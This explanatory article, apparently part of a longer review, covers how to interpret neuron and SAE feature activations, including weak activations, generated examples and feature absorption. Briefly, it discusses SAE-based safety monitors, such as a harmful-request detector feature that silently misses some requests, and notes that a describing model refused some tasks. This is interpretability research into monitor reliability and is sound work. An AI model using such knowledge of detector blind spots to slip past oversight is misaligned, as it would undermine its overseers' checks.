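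The judge also made mistakes with the trained model's texts when a concept was about form. For "structured lists", every text the model wrote was a list, but the items were about politics, and the judge relied on the topic instead of the format. Top-activating examples from a corpus have the same weakness, because a reader has to guess which of their shared properties the unit responds to.

A larger corpus would help somewhat. In a separate test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to match internal states taken from ordinary text. The best passage in 1.25 million tokens had a similarity to the target of 0.50, and each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025, reaching 0.57 at 10 million. The best of eight passages from the trained model reached 0.82. If similarity kept rising at the same rate, which nobody has checked, the corpus would need about 10 billion tokens to reach 0.82.

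But a higher activation doesn't always make a passage more informative. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also made small changes to the language model so that a trigger word, such as "Norway", led it to produce unrelated words, such as "rage, hate, destroy". Each change adds a single direction to the model's state, so texts that activate that direction should mention the unrelated words. These words appeared in 85% of the trained model's samples, but in only 2% of the top 16 passages from a search of 10 million short passages.

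Searching sixteen times as much text raised the highest similarity to the direction from 0.081 to 0.088, but didn't increase the share of top passages that mentioned the words. The trained model's texts were far more revealing, even though their similarities were lower, averaging 0.066 for the best of 16. All these values are close to the 0.065 that the search reached for random directions. When no ordinary text activates a direction strongly, the ranking of the top passages may be mostly noise.

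### Better at naming, worse at describing

The trained model's texts identified steering vectors well but led to worse descriptions of SAE features than corpus passages did. A language model wrote one description of each feature from 16 generated texts and another from the 16 top passages in the corpus. A judge then used each description to pick out new passages that activate the feature. The judge's accuracy averaged 68% with the descriptions from generated texts and 81% with those from corpus passages, where guessing gives 50%.

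Most of the difference came from the lower coverage already mentioned. The descriptions from generated texts were slightly better on passages that didn't activate the feature, correctly rejecting 99% of them compared with 91%. These descriptions were accurate about a small part of what each feature responds to.

Texts that activate a feature more strongly can lead to a less accurate description of it. The top generated texts for feature 68830 activated it up to 16.98, above the corpus maximum of 15.71, but they were all variations on one sentence, in which an analysis identifies dozens of or numerous known compounds. The resulting description, about computational analyses that uncover known and novel compounds, was 62% accurate. The corpus passages covered genes, drugs and earlier studies. From them, the language model wrote a description about reporting scientific findings in general, which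 was 88% accurate.

The two results are consistent because the tests require different things. A judge needs only one clear example to choose a concept from a list of ten, and the more typical an example is, the clearer it is. Recognising everything that activates a feature requires knowing how far the category extends, which typical examples don't show.

The comparison somewhat favours the corpus examples, because the test passages also came from a corpus and the corpus examples contained nearly twice as much text as the generated ones. The two averages also don't cover exactly the same features, because the describing model refused to describe some features more often when given generated texts. None of these problems seems large enough to explain such a difference in coverage, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't test examples of equal length.

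They also gave a language model 16 corpus passages for each of the 512 SAE features and asked it to write new text that would activate the feature. On average, all eight attempts failed for only about 5% of features, compared with 11% when the trained model had to work from the direction alone. Failures were most common for features tied to a template or to repeated text, at 10% to 12%, and very rare for features about a topic, at 0.2%. The test is lenient, since one success in eight is enough and the model could stay close to the examples. Still, it shows that corpus examples usually contain enough information to produce another input that activates the feature.

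### When the maximum is at the start of the text

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) repeated parts of Templeton and colleagues' work, using public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the language model Llama 3.1. They found it hard to tell features with similar themes apart, and ask whether automatically written descriptions could hide abnormal activation patterns. As their title suggests, a feature with a sensible name can activate on a word that is merely spelled similarly.

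The start of a text can produce another misleading kind of top list. Many language models put a special marker before every text, and the internal state at that marker is often far larger than at any other token. An SAE feature's activation depends on the size of the state as well as its direction, since

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers and θ is the angle between them. Suppose w has length 1 and ordinary states have length 100. A passage that matches the feature fairly well, with a cosine of 0.2, gives w·x = 20. If the state at the marker has length 5,000, a cosine of only 0.02 gives w·x = 100. The marker then has the feature's highest activation even though it hardly matches the feature's direction at all.

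In a model that reads from left to right, nothing comes before the start-of-text marker, so the model's state at the marker is the same in every text. If a unit responds most strongly to the marker, every text ties for first place, and the top 20 examples are 20 copies of the marker followed by unrelated text. Someone who reads the words after the marker is in effect looking at a random set of passages, and in the BERT study both annotators found a pattern in 14% of random sets.

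The recorded maximum also affects how researchers treat the feature's other activations. If they rescale activations so that the maximum is 10, as in the GPT-2 pipeline, the good match in this example scores only 2. Researchers who steer a model often set a feature to a multiple of its maximum. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, set their "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum. With a maximum of 100 instead of 20, the same multiple would set the feature five times as high.

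The number of features with this problem depends on the model and on whether the SAE's developers left the marker out of training. The remedy is to ignore the marker and sort the activations again. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do something similar by placing an extra token before each passage and taking the maximum over the passage alone. If no activations remain, "start of text" is the right description of the feature. If ordinary passages remain, they are the ones to read, even though their activations are well below the recorded maximum.

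## What do weaker activations mean?

The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature whose strongest activations nearly all fall on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues named it after the bridge. They then took about 1,000 of its non-zero activations and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well that description fitted each one. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text).

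The ratings were high for the strongest activations but dropped as the activations weakened. Examples with weaker activations included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

### A name that fits under a tenth of the activations

Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming features after their top-activating examples. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits its feature's top examples perfectly, but on Aizi's reading of the published graph, it fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and the median activation got a rating of 0. Aizi compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

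The 10% figure is rough because Aizi estimated it by eye. The median rating is more informative. A rating of 1 meant that the text had only a vague connection to the description, so a passage about Alcatraz, for example, should have received at least a 1. If the median is 0, at least half of the activations aren't even on text about related subjects, unless Claude 3 Opus rated more strictly than it was instructed to.

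Templeton and colleagues weren't very concerned about this, because they expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve coverage at the weak end without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. But that error is a sum of squares, so dropping an activation a tenth as large as the maximum adds only about a hundredth as much error as dropping the maximum. The error would increase only slightly whether or not the weak activations carried any information.

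Their argument that the largest activations have the most impact on the model is plausible within a single feature, since an activation of 10 adds ten times as much of the feature's direction to the state as an activation of 1. But weak activations are much more common, and their effects add up. A commenter on Aizi's post suggests weighting each activation by its strength. If the 10% of activations that fit the feature's name were nine times as strong as the rest on average, they would supply half of the feature's total output. The name would fit much better by that measure, but it would still leave half of the output unexplained.

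Activation strength is a less reliable guide to importance when comparing different features. In one example from Templeton and colleagues, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect.

How much the low coverage matters depends on what someone wants to do with the feature. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the feature's name for the purpose of steering the model, but it is little evidence about weak activations, because the experiment pushed the feature far beyond any value found in the text they searched. Aizi gives the contrasting example of a safety system that shuts a model down whenever a "code error" feature activates. If many of the feature's weaker activations fall on correct code, the system will raise frequent false alarms.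 A higher threshold would reduce them but miss some real errors.

### A feature with a description that a program can check

Bricken and colleagues had earlier checked a simpler feature over its whole range. It comes from an SAE with 4,096 features, which they trained on a language model with a single layer, and it activates on Arabic script, including text in Farsi and Urdu. The characters of this script occupy known blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number. Bricken and colleagues could therefore score each piece of text s without a language model, by estimating how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally:

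log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The script's share is 25% among tokens where the feature is barely active and 98% among tokens where its activation is above 5.

Bricken and colleagues also weighted the activations by strength and found that Arabic script accounts for most of the feature's total activation. Weighting makes sense in a one-layer model because a feature's effect on next-token scores is nearly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for larger models. In the passages they show, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text even where the activation was about half as strong as in the top group, so at least the mid-range activations contribute to the model's predictions.

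The gap between 81% and Aizi's 10% is hard to interpret. The bridge feature comes from a much larger model and SAE, and a language model judged its fit, while a program judged the Arabic feature's. Bricken and colleagues also picked features that were easy to analyse. In both cases, though, the description fits weaker activations less well, and there are several possible reasons.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

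Activation might measure how close an input is to a single concept, much as people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. The bridge feature would then activate strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on Alcatraz. Activation might instead measure how confident the model is that the concept is present. A passage about "the bridge" in an unnamed city would then activate the feature weakly until something identified the city. The unit might also respond to several concepts at different strengths, as in the earlier example with concepts A and B. Finally, weak activations might be errors, caused by interference between concepts in the model or by an imperfect SAE.

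| Explanation | What weak activations should fall on | What should make a weak activation stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to one concept | Clear cases of related things | Swapping the item for one more like the best examples |
| Confidence that the concept is present | Ambiguous or partly hidden cases of the concept | Evidence that settles whether it is present |
| Several concepts | Clear cases of another concept, mostly near a typical strength of their own | Switching to the concept with stronger activations |
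| Interference or an imperfect SAE | Inputs with no common subject | More of whatever else is active on the same input |

Interference follows from the formula for a feature's activation, ReLU(w·x + b). Suppose the state x is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept, and all the directions have length 1. If b is −3, a passage that contains the bridge concept at strength 10 and nothing else gives the bridge feature an activation of 7. Now take a passage about tax law that doesn't mention a bridge but contains 40 other concepts, each at strength 5. If each of their directions has a cosine of just 0.02 with w, then

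w·x = 40 × 5 × 0.02 = 4

and the bridge feature has an activation of 1. No single concept in the passage resembles a bridge, but together they get past the threshold.

An imperfect SAE can produce the same activation even when the model doesn't represent a bridge at all in the passage. The SAE might have learned a slightly wrong w or a b that is too close to zero. Interference in the model's own state can affect its later layers, whereas an error in the SAE affects only the people who use it.

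Closeness is also hard to separate from interference. Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings often have similar directions. If the direction for Alcatraz has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction for the bridge, a passage about Alcatraz at strength 10 gives w·x = 5 and an activation of 2. The arithmetic is the same whether we call this graded closeness or interference from a neighbouring concept. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher would have to find out whether the model uses the overlap.

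The description itself may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weaker activations, a possibility Templeton and colleagues also mention. Their "transit infrastructure" feature activates weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They treat this as a related idea, and perhaps the feature does represent something broader, like a passage through an obstacle. But a reader who already knows the description can find some connection to many texts, so a few examples like this are weak evidence that weaker activations mark closely related ideas.

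### What the simple features support

The figures for Arabic script fit the confidence explanation quite well. Even the weakest activations fall on Arabic script 25% of the time, about 190 times as often as chance, and the strongest fall on it almost every time. Tokens can also be ambiguous, because the tokenizer often splits a single Arabic character into two pieces, and a piece can be less distinctive than the whole character.

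But interference could also produce this rising percentage. If all the Arabic tokens had moderate or strong activations and a scattering of unrelated tokens had weak ones, the share of Arabic would still grow with activation strength. Telling the two explanations apart would require reading the 75% of barely active tokens that aren't in Arabic script. If weak activations reflect low confidence, those tokens should look as if they could be Arabic or could be about to turn into Arabic, but if they come from interference, the tokens should have nothing in common.

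Some evidence suggests that interference or an imperfect SAE causes some weak activations. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same data from a different random start, then trained an SAE on it. The second SAE had a very similar feature, whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with the first feature's, but it was more specific to Arabic script at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the first feature's weak activations therefore depended on the randomness of training rather than on the text. Both the language model and the SAE changed, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

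Bricken and colleagues' feature for DNA sequences shows why weak activations shouldn't be dismissed too quickly. A program counted a string as DNA only if it consisted of the letters A, C, G and T. All ten random examples with activations above 6 passed this test, but many weaker ones failed. When the researchers read a set of examples on which the feature and the program disagreed, all but two involved DNA. Some had spaces between groups of letters, for instance. The feature also activated on the characters that usually come just before a sequence, and removing the feature there made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed. The weak activations were mostly related to DNA, and the description of the feature was too narrow.

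### The weakest activations in a vision model

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the whole range of activations for neurons in the last layer of the image model ResNet-18. They used photographs with every region labelled for the objects, colours and scenes it shows. Earlier methods had compared such labels only with the highest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three labels, such as "black or blue or sky", that best matched the places where the activation fell in that range.

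In the lowest range, the search gave nearly every neuron one of a few labels that combined colours and very common things. The team ran the same search on untrained networks, whose activations mean nothing, and got similar labels in all five ranges. They call these default labels, because the search returns them when there is nothing better to find.

| Range of activation | Neurons with a default label | Overlap between label and activations | Share of the activations that the label covers |
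|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 54% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 49% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 22% |

The overlap score is the area where label and activation coincide, divided by the area covered by at least one of them. The score is highest in the lowest activation range, where the labels are least informative, because a label like "black or blue or grey" fits a large part of almost any photograph. A researcher who judged the labels by score alone would conclude that the weakest activations are the best understood.

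The default labels are good evidence that the weakest activations in this layer are close to noise. This supports interference, or at least counts against closeness and confidence at the bottom of the range. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a weak activation that depended on something the labels don't describe, such as the angle of an edge, would also get a default label.

La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer of another model, DenseNet-161, where neurons can have negative values. In the middle range, which contains the values near zero, 95% of neurons had default labels, compared with only 5% in both the most negative and the highest ranges. Whether a neuron gets default labels in a range therefore depends on how far the values are from zero, and a list of top-activating examples for such a neuron leaves out the inputs that give it strongly negative values.

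### Why more ranges mean more polysemantic neurons

La Rosa and colleagues then read the labels for 128 neurons to see whether each neuron's labels were related. They judged about 85% of the neurons to be polysemantic. An earlier study by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, which looked only at the highest activations, found 31%. Neuron 368 is one of the clearer cases, responding to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges.

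This seems to be strong support for the view that units respond to several concepts at different strengths, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing. A neuron in the newer study counted as having a single meaning only if the labels in all five ranges were related, so it had many more chances to fail. Suppose each range had the same 31% chance of introducing something unrelated, independently of the others. The share of neurons that fail in at least one range would be

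1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84

which is almost exactly what La Rosa and colleagues found. The ranges of a real neuron are not independent, so the match is partly a coincidence. It does show that the jump from 31% to 85% could occur even if weaker activations were no more mixed than strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues also say that the judgement of what counts as related was subjective and that the figures are only an indication.

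The other 15% of neurons had related labels across their activation range. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. La Rosa and colleagues noticed a broader trend of this kind, which they call progressive specialisation. Moderate activations tend to go with general things such as buildings and sky, and stronger ones with particular objects. Both often occur in the same photograph, with the weaker activations in a ring around the object that produces the strongest.

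That pattern fits a neuron whose activation tracks how closely the input resembles one concept, but the activation could also track how likely the concept is to be present. A neuron in a vision model responds to a patch of the image, and a patch beside an object may contain the object's edge or surroundings in which the object is likely to appear. A moderate activation there could mean "something like the object" or "probably the object".

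### The same class at every strength

In a text classifier, the subject can stay the same as a feature's activation changes. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present a tool for examining SAE features in such models and demonstrate it on a version of BERT that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. For each feature, the tool groups articles by their highest activation and plots the classifier's average probability for each topic within each group.

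One feature activates on sports statistics, such as the figures in a match report. The classifier gave "sports" a high probability at every level of this feature's activation. This is evidence that the weaker activations reflect neither a second, unrelated concept nor interference from unrelated text, since either would cause the feature to activate on articles about other topics.

The result is less clear about the other two explanations. Activation could measure confidence that an article is about sport even if the probability of "sports" doesn't rise with it. An article usually contains plenty of other signs that it is about sport, so the classifier could assign a high probability even when this feature is only weakly active. News topics are also broad, so the weak activations could be on injuries or transfer fees and the plot would still look perfect. The result also covers only one feature,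 and the people who tried the tool found others that they couldn't interpret.

### Does each concept have its own band?

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, make the strongest case for several concepts at different strengths. They recorded neurons in four language models while the models read texts with labels, including the same four news topics. For a given topic, a neuron's activations form a roughly bell-shaped curve. Haider and colleagues report that the curves for different topics have different centres and limited overlap, so a researcher could link each topic to a band of activation in place of a whole neuron. They define the band for a topic as

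[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the neuron's average activation on texts about the topic and σ is the standard deviation. The band contains almost all of the neuron's activations on that topic.

To test the idea, they tried to make a model unable to recognise one topic. They set a large share of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to zero, either on all texts or only when the activation was inside the topic's band. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two larger models. DBpedia is a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

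| Model and texts | Target topic, whole neurons | Target topic, band only | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

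Altering only the band harmed performance on the target topic about as much as altering whole neurons, and harmed performance on other topics less. It also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. Setting the news bands to zero raised Llama's perplexity (lower is better) from 7.0 to 8.0, while setting whole neurons to zero raised it to 12.8. Haider and colleagues found a similar advantage when they applied the method to SAE features.

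Some of this advantage is built into the comparison. Zeroing a band changes only some of a neuron's values, so it would probably do less damage than zeroing the whole neuron even if the bands had no connection to meaning. A fairer control would zero an equal share of each neuron's values, using a different topic's band or a random one. The case for a connection would be much stronger if the neuron's real sports band did more damage on sports, and less on everything else, than these control bands did.

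The side damage in Llama is also very large. Removing one news topic by its bands still lowered the other topics' scores by 48 points, which is hard to explain if the bands hardly overlap. Haider and colleagues' measurements suggest that the bands often overlap. For Llama on news, only 18% of topic pairs overlapped by less than a quarter, and 28% overlapped by more than three-quarters. For emotions, the figures were 4% and 42%. The topics were well separated mainly in BERT, where 86% of DBpedia pairs overlapped by less than a quarter. BERT had extra training in telling the topics apart, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 had it too and its news topics overlapped almost as much as Llama's.

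The bell shapes don't by themselves show that a neuron encodes a concept, because a quantity that adds up many small influences tends to form a bell curve whatever it represents. Nearly all of the neurons in Llama passed a test for approximate normality, including those that do little to distinguish topics. Random groups of articles with no topic in common would probably also give bell curves, but their centres would coincide. The evidence for a concept is therefore the distance between the centres, and the overlap figures show that this distance is often small.

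Labelled news topics also give only limited support for a general claim about concepts. Every article has exactly one of four labels, so the analysis can find at most four bands per neuron, whatever the neuron responds to. A neuron that responded to numbers would have a higher average activation on sport and business articles than on world news, and would seem to have a band for each topic.

Haider and colleagues did read some of the texts. For one neuron, technology articles near the centre of the band were about microprocessors, those at the upper edge mixed technology with business, and those at the lower edge included some sport or world news. They take this as a sign that different concepts occupy different bands. It could equally be a gradual change along one dimension, which is closer to the first explanation than the third. The language model that summarised the texts was also given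 the topic names and each text's position in the band, which may have biased its summaries towards showing these transitions.

Like the neurons in the earlier BERT study, these have a value on every text, so a low value does not mean the text contains a weaker form of whatever produces a high one. We can therefore learn less from the bands about the weak activations of SAE features.

### A bias that only the middle of the range shows

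O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, describe a case where the top examples are correct but hide something important. They trained a small network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position revealed the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. They then ranked images by the network's raw score for "square", the activation of one of its output neurons.

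The top six images all showed large squares, with no pattern in their positions. From these alone, a reader would conclude that the neuron responds to squares, perhaps to big ones. The team also drew six images at random from around the point where the score changes sign. Three showed objects on the left that weren't squares, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. The network evidently used a position on the left as evidence of a square, even though the top six images showed no sign of this.

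Twelve images are too few to prove much, but O'Mahony and colleagues also found faint traces of position in the network's internal states. An accuracy test wouldn't have raised suspicion, because this amount of bias slightly improved the network's results on unbiased images.

They then used the middle of the range to repair classifiers trained on real photographs. In one dataset, CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. They kept the training images with scores near zero, removed those with doubtful labels and sorted the rest into three clusters. One showed hair between brown and blond, another contained odd images such as badly lit ones, and the third showed blond people with features usually seen as masculine. The third cluster pointed to the bias, and they retrained the last layer on a more balanced selection of images.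 In the other dataset, Waterbirds, the background usually indicates whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the worst group before | Accuracy on the worst group after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |

An older method that clusters all the images, not just those in the middle of the range, reached only 53.7% on the worst group in CelebA and 76.2% in Waterbirds. The methods differ in other ways, but selecting the middle probably helped. When O'Mahony and colleagues plotted all of CelebA, the common groups obscured the rare ones, which stood out much more among the images with scores near zero.

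These results fit the confidence explanation. The score for "square" adds up evidence from several cues. A large square gets a high score wherever it is, so position makes no visible difference among the highest-scoring images. Near zero, the evidence is mixed, and a minor cue can determine which images score in that range. But we would expect this of an output neuron, because training pushes its score to reflect how likely the class is. Nobody trains a hidden neuron or an SAE feature to do that, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers for later work.

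### Separating the explanations with one feature

To see how a researcher could test all four explanations, suppose a vision feature activates strongly on tennis balls and more weakly on tennis courts. As in progressive specialisation, the setting appears at weaker activations and the object at stronger ones. Courts might activate the feature because they are close to the idea of tennis, because they make a ball likely, because the feature represents courts as well as balls, or because the model's directions for balls and courts happen to overlap. These explanations are hard to tell apart using ordinary photographs, since balls and courts usually appear together.

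A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. A sharp photograph of a whole court with no ball on it should still activate the feature weakly if the activation measures closeness to the concept, but the activation should fall towards zero if it measures confidence that a ball is present. The confidence explanation also predicts that the activation will rise as a blurred or half-hidden ball comes into view, even if nothing else in the picture changes.

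Photographs of other sports help distinguish closeness to one concept from the presence of a second. If weaker activations reflect closeness, they should form a smooth ranking, perhaps with padel and squash courts between tennis courts and car parks. If the feature represents two separate concepts, activations for clear photographs of courts should cluster around one value and those for clear photographs of balls around another, with few in between. A plot of the activations for each kind of photograph would show these clusters, provided the photographs were an ordinary sample and not selected for their activation.

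Testing for interference requires no new photographs. Every other feature's activation on an image is known, as is the cosine between its direction and w, so the sum from the tax-law example predicts how strongly the tennis feature should activate when no ball is present. If those predictions closely match the weak activations, interference is enough to explain them. Training a second SAE on the same model would show how much the SAE itself contributes, because the two SAEs' own errors should fall on different images. Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they also changed the language model.

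The last test is to remove only the weak activations. If the model gets worse at recognising tennis courts, it was using those activations, and "tennis ball" is too narrow a name for the feature, however well it fits the top examples. If nothing changes, the weak activations can be ignored for that purpose. However, the commenter who suggested weighting activations by strength also points out that weak activations of several features at once might represent a concept such as deception. Removing them from one feature at a time could then have no visible effect, even though removing them from all the features together would.

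## Which similar inputs does a unit fail to respond to?

Suppose a company wants to block harmful requests to its chatbot and finds an SAE feature that seems to detect them. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the feature activates on 60 of those and on nothing else. Someone who reads all 60, including those that activate it weakly, will see only harmful requests and won't learn that the detector misses the other 40.

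The feature's activation is zero on these 40 requests, as it was on the missed occurrences of concept A in the earlier worked example, so even a fair sample of activating inputs would leave them out. Lowering the detector's threshold wouldn't separate them from unrelated requests, such as one for a soup recipe, because the feature is zero on those too.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looks for such misses by having a language model write texts that should activate a feature. It also uses the example of a harmful-request feature, to show that misses matter for research as well as for detection. If the feature responds to only some harmful requests, studying it shows how the model handles those, which may differ from how it handles the rest.

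### Writing texts that ought to activate a feature

For each feature, Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens of text and collected the ten strongest activating examples, plus five more drawn at random with a preference for stronger activations. Each example contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They gave GPT-4.1-mini all 15 examples and had it write ten new texts with the same common traits and about the same variety. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate it.

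One feature activates on the word "resource". Its examples include a question about the Java equivalent of a JavaScript resource folder. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a question about setting up the resource directory in a Python program.

The prompt for GPT-4.1-mini didn't include a description of the feature. If a feature doesn't activate on texts written from a description, the feature may have failed to detect relevant text or the description may be wrong, and the score can't distinguish between the two. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

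The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but scored only 2,061. They dropped features with fewer than 15 activating examples, and features that failed to activate on more than a tenth of their own examples once the surrounding text was removed. The second rule is reasonable because a feature that needs long context would fail on any short text, but the features it leaves are probably simpler and more common than average. Across 112 smaller SAEs, Tian and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 0.83 before this rule and 0.98 after it. Some of the low scores it removed may have come from features that really fail to respond to similar inputs.

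Most of the 2,061 features had high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues also scored each feature's interpretability, or how well a language model can use the feature's description to predict which texts activate it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about one in sixteen features that looked well understood failed to activate on at least half of the texts written to resemble their own examples.

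Ten texts give only a rough estimate of how often any one feature responds to similar texts. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts will activate on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 features that did so probably respond more often than their results suggest. Such a feature would almost never activate on two or fewer, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 that did.

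### Whether the silent texts really fit

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people several of a feature's activating examples next to one other text, without telling them its source. People rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated.

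This is good evidence that most of the silent texts fit, though the comparison is small. With only 24 real examples, the true figure for them could be from about 64% to 93%. One of the three researchers helped with the ratings and may have had some sense of which texts a language model had written.

Some of the misses may occur because too little text comes before the relevant word. In about 30% of the generated texts, the word meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it, and failures were more common in those texts. Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues think three of them may have had zero sensitivity because the generated texts began with the relevant words.

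### Larger SAEs miss more

Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. The filter removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the larger ones, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. But sensitivity still declined with size when Tian and colleagues loosened or tightened the filter, and when they adjusted for how often features activate. They also found the same decline in seven types of smaller SAE.

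Researchers build larger SAEs to get more specific features, which are often easier to name. These specific features may also be part of why sensitivity falls, because they can respond to inputs in place of a more general feature.

### A feature for S that is silent on "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* by studying the first letters of words, which have the advantage of being beyond dispute. For each letter, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal state and learns from labelled words. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

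In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 activates on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". The model still encodes the first letter of "short", and a probe detects it. Feature 1085 activates instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word.

Feature 1085 also carries the information that "short" starts with S. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model became much less likely to answer "S", and zeroing any other feature had a much smaller effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test.

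In *feature absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that fit both. The general feature therefore has an exception that its top-activating examples don't reveal.

### Why training rewards the gap

An SAE has to rebuild the model's state with as little activation as possible, and it can use less by leaving the general feature off. Suppose 25% of inputs begin with S, and 5% of inputs are the word "short". Each concept has a strength of 1 when it is present.

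| Solution | S words other than "short" (20% of inputs) | "Short" (5% of inputs) | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | S feature at 1 | S feature at 1, "short" feature at 1 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | S feature at 1 | "Short" feature at 1 | 0.25 |

Both solutions rebuild the state perfectly, because under absorption the "short" feature's direction is the sum of the two concepts' directions. Training therefore favours absorption, which has the lower total, even though it reduces the S feature's sensitivity from 100% to 80%. If every feature's direction must have length 1, the total under absorption is about 0.27, still below 0.30.

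Chanin and colleagues proved that total activation falls steadily as absorption increases. They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and the gap appeared in what it learned, but not when the two concepts occurred independently. Some SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalising total activation. Absorption helps these SAEs too, because it leaves room for another active feature.

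Absorption can also be partial. In one version of the artificial data, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature still activated when both concepts were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A clear example of a concept can therefore produce only a weak activation if a more specific feature already represents part of that concept.

### How common absorption is, and how to reduce it

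Chanin and colleagues took the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly and measured the *absorption rate*, the share on which none of the letter's main features activate and one other feature clearly supplies the letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more features or fewer active at a time. The true rate is probably higher, because their count leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features together supply the letter.

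Their method also works only in the early and middle layers. In later layers, the model has already copied the letter to the place where it gives its answer, so changing a feature on the original word has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, avoids this problem by measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction.

Two later studies show how much the rate depends on training. Both used SAEs with 65,536 features on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) allowed an average of 40 active features per token, and *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100.

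| Type of SAE | Absorption rate, 40 active features | Absorption rate, 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Matryoshka | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| OrtSAE | not tested | 0.08 |
| C²R | not tested | 0.07 |

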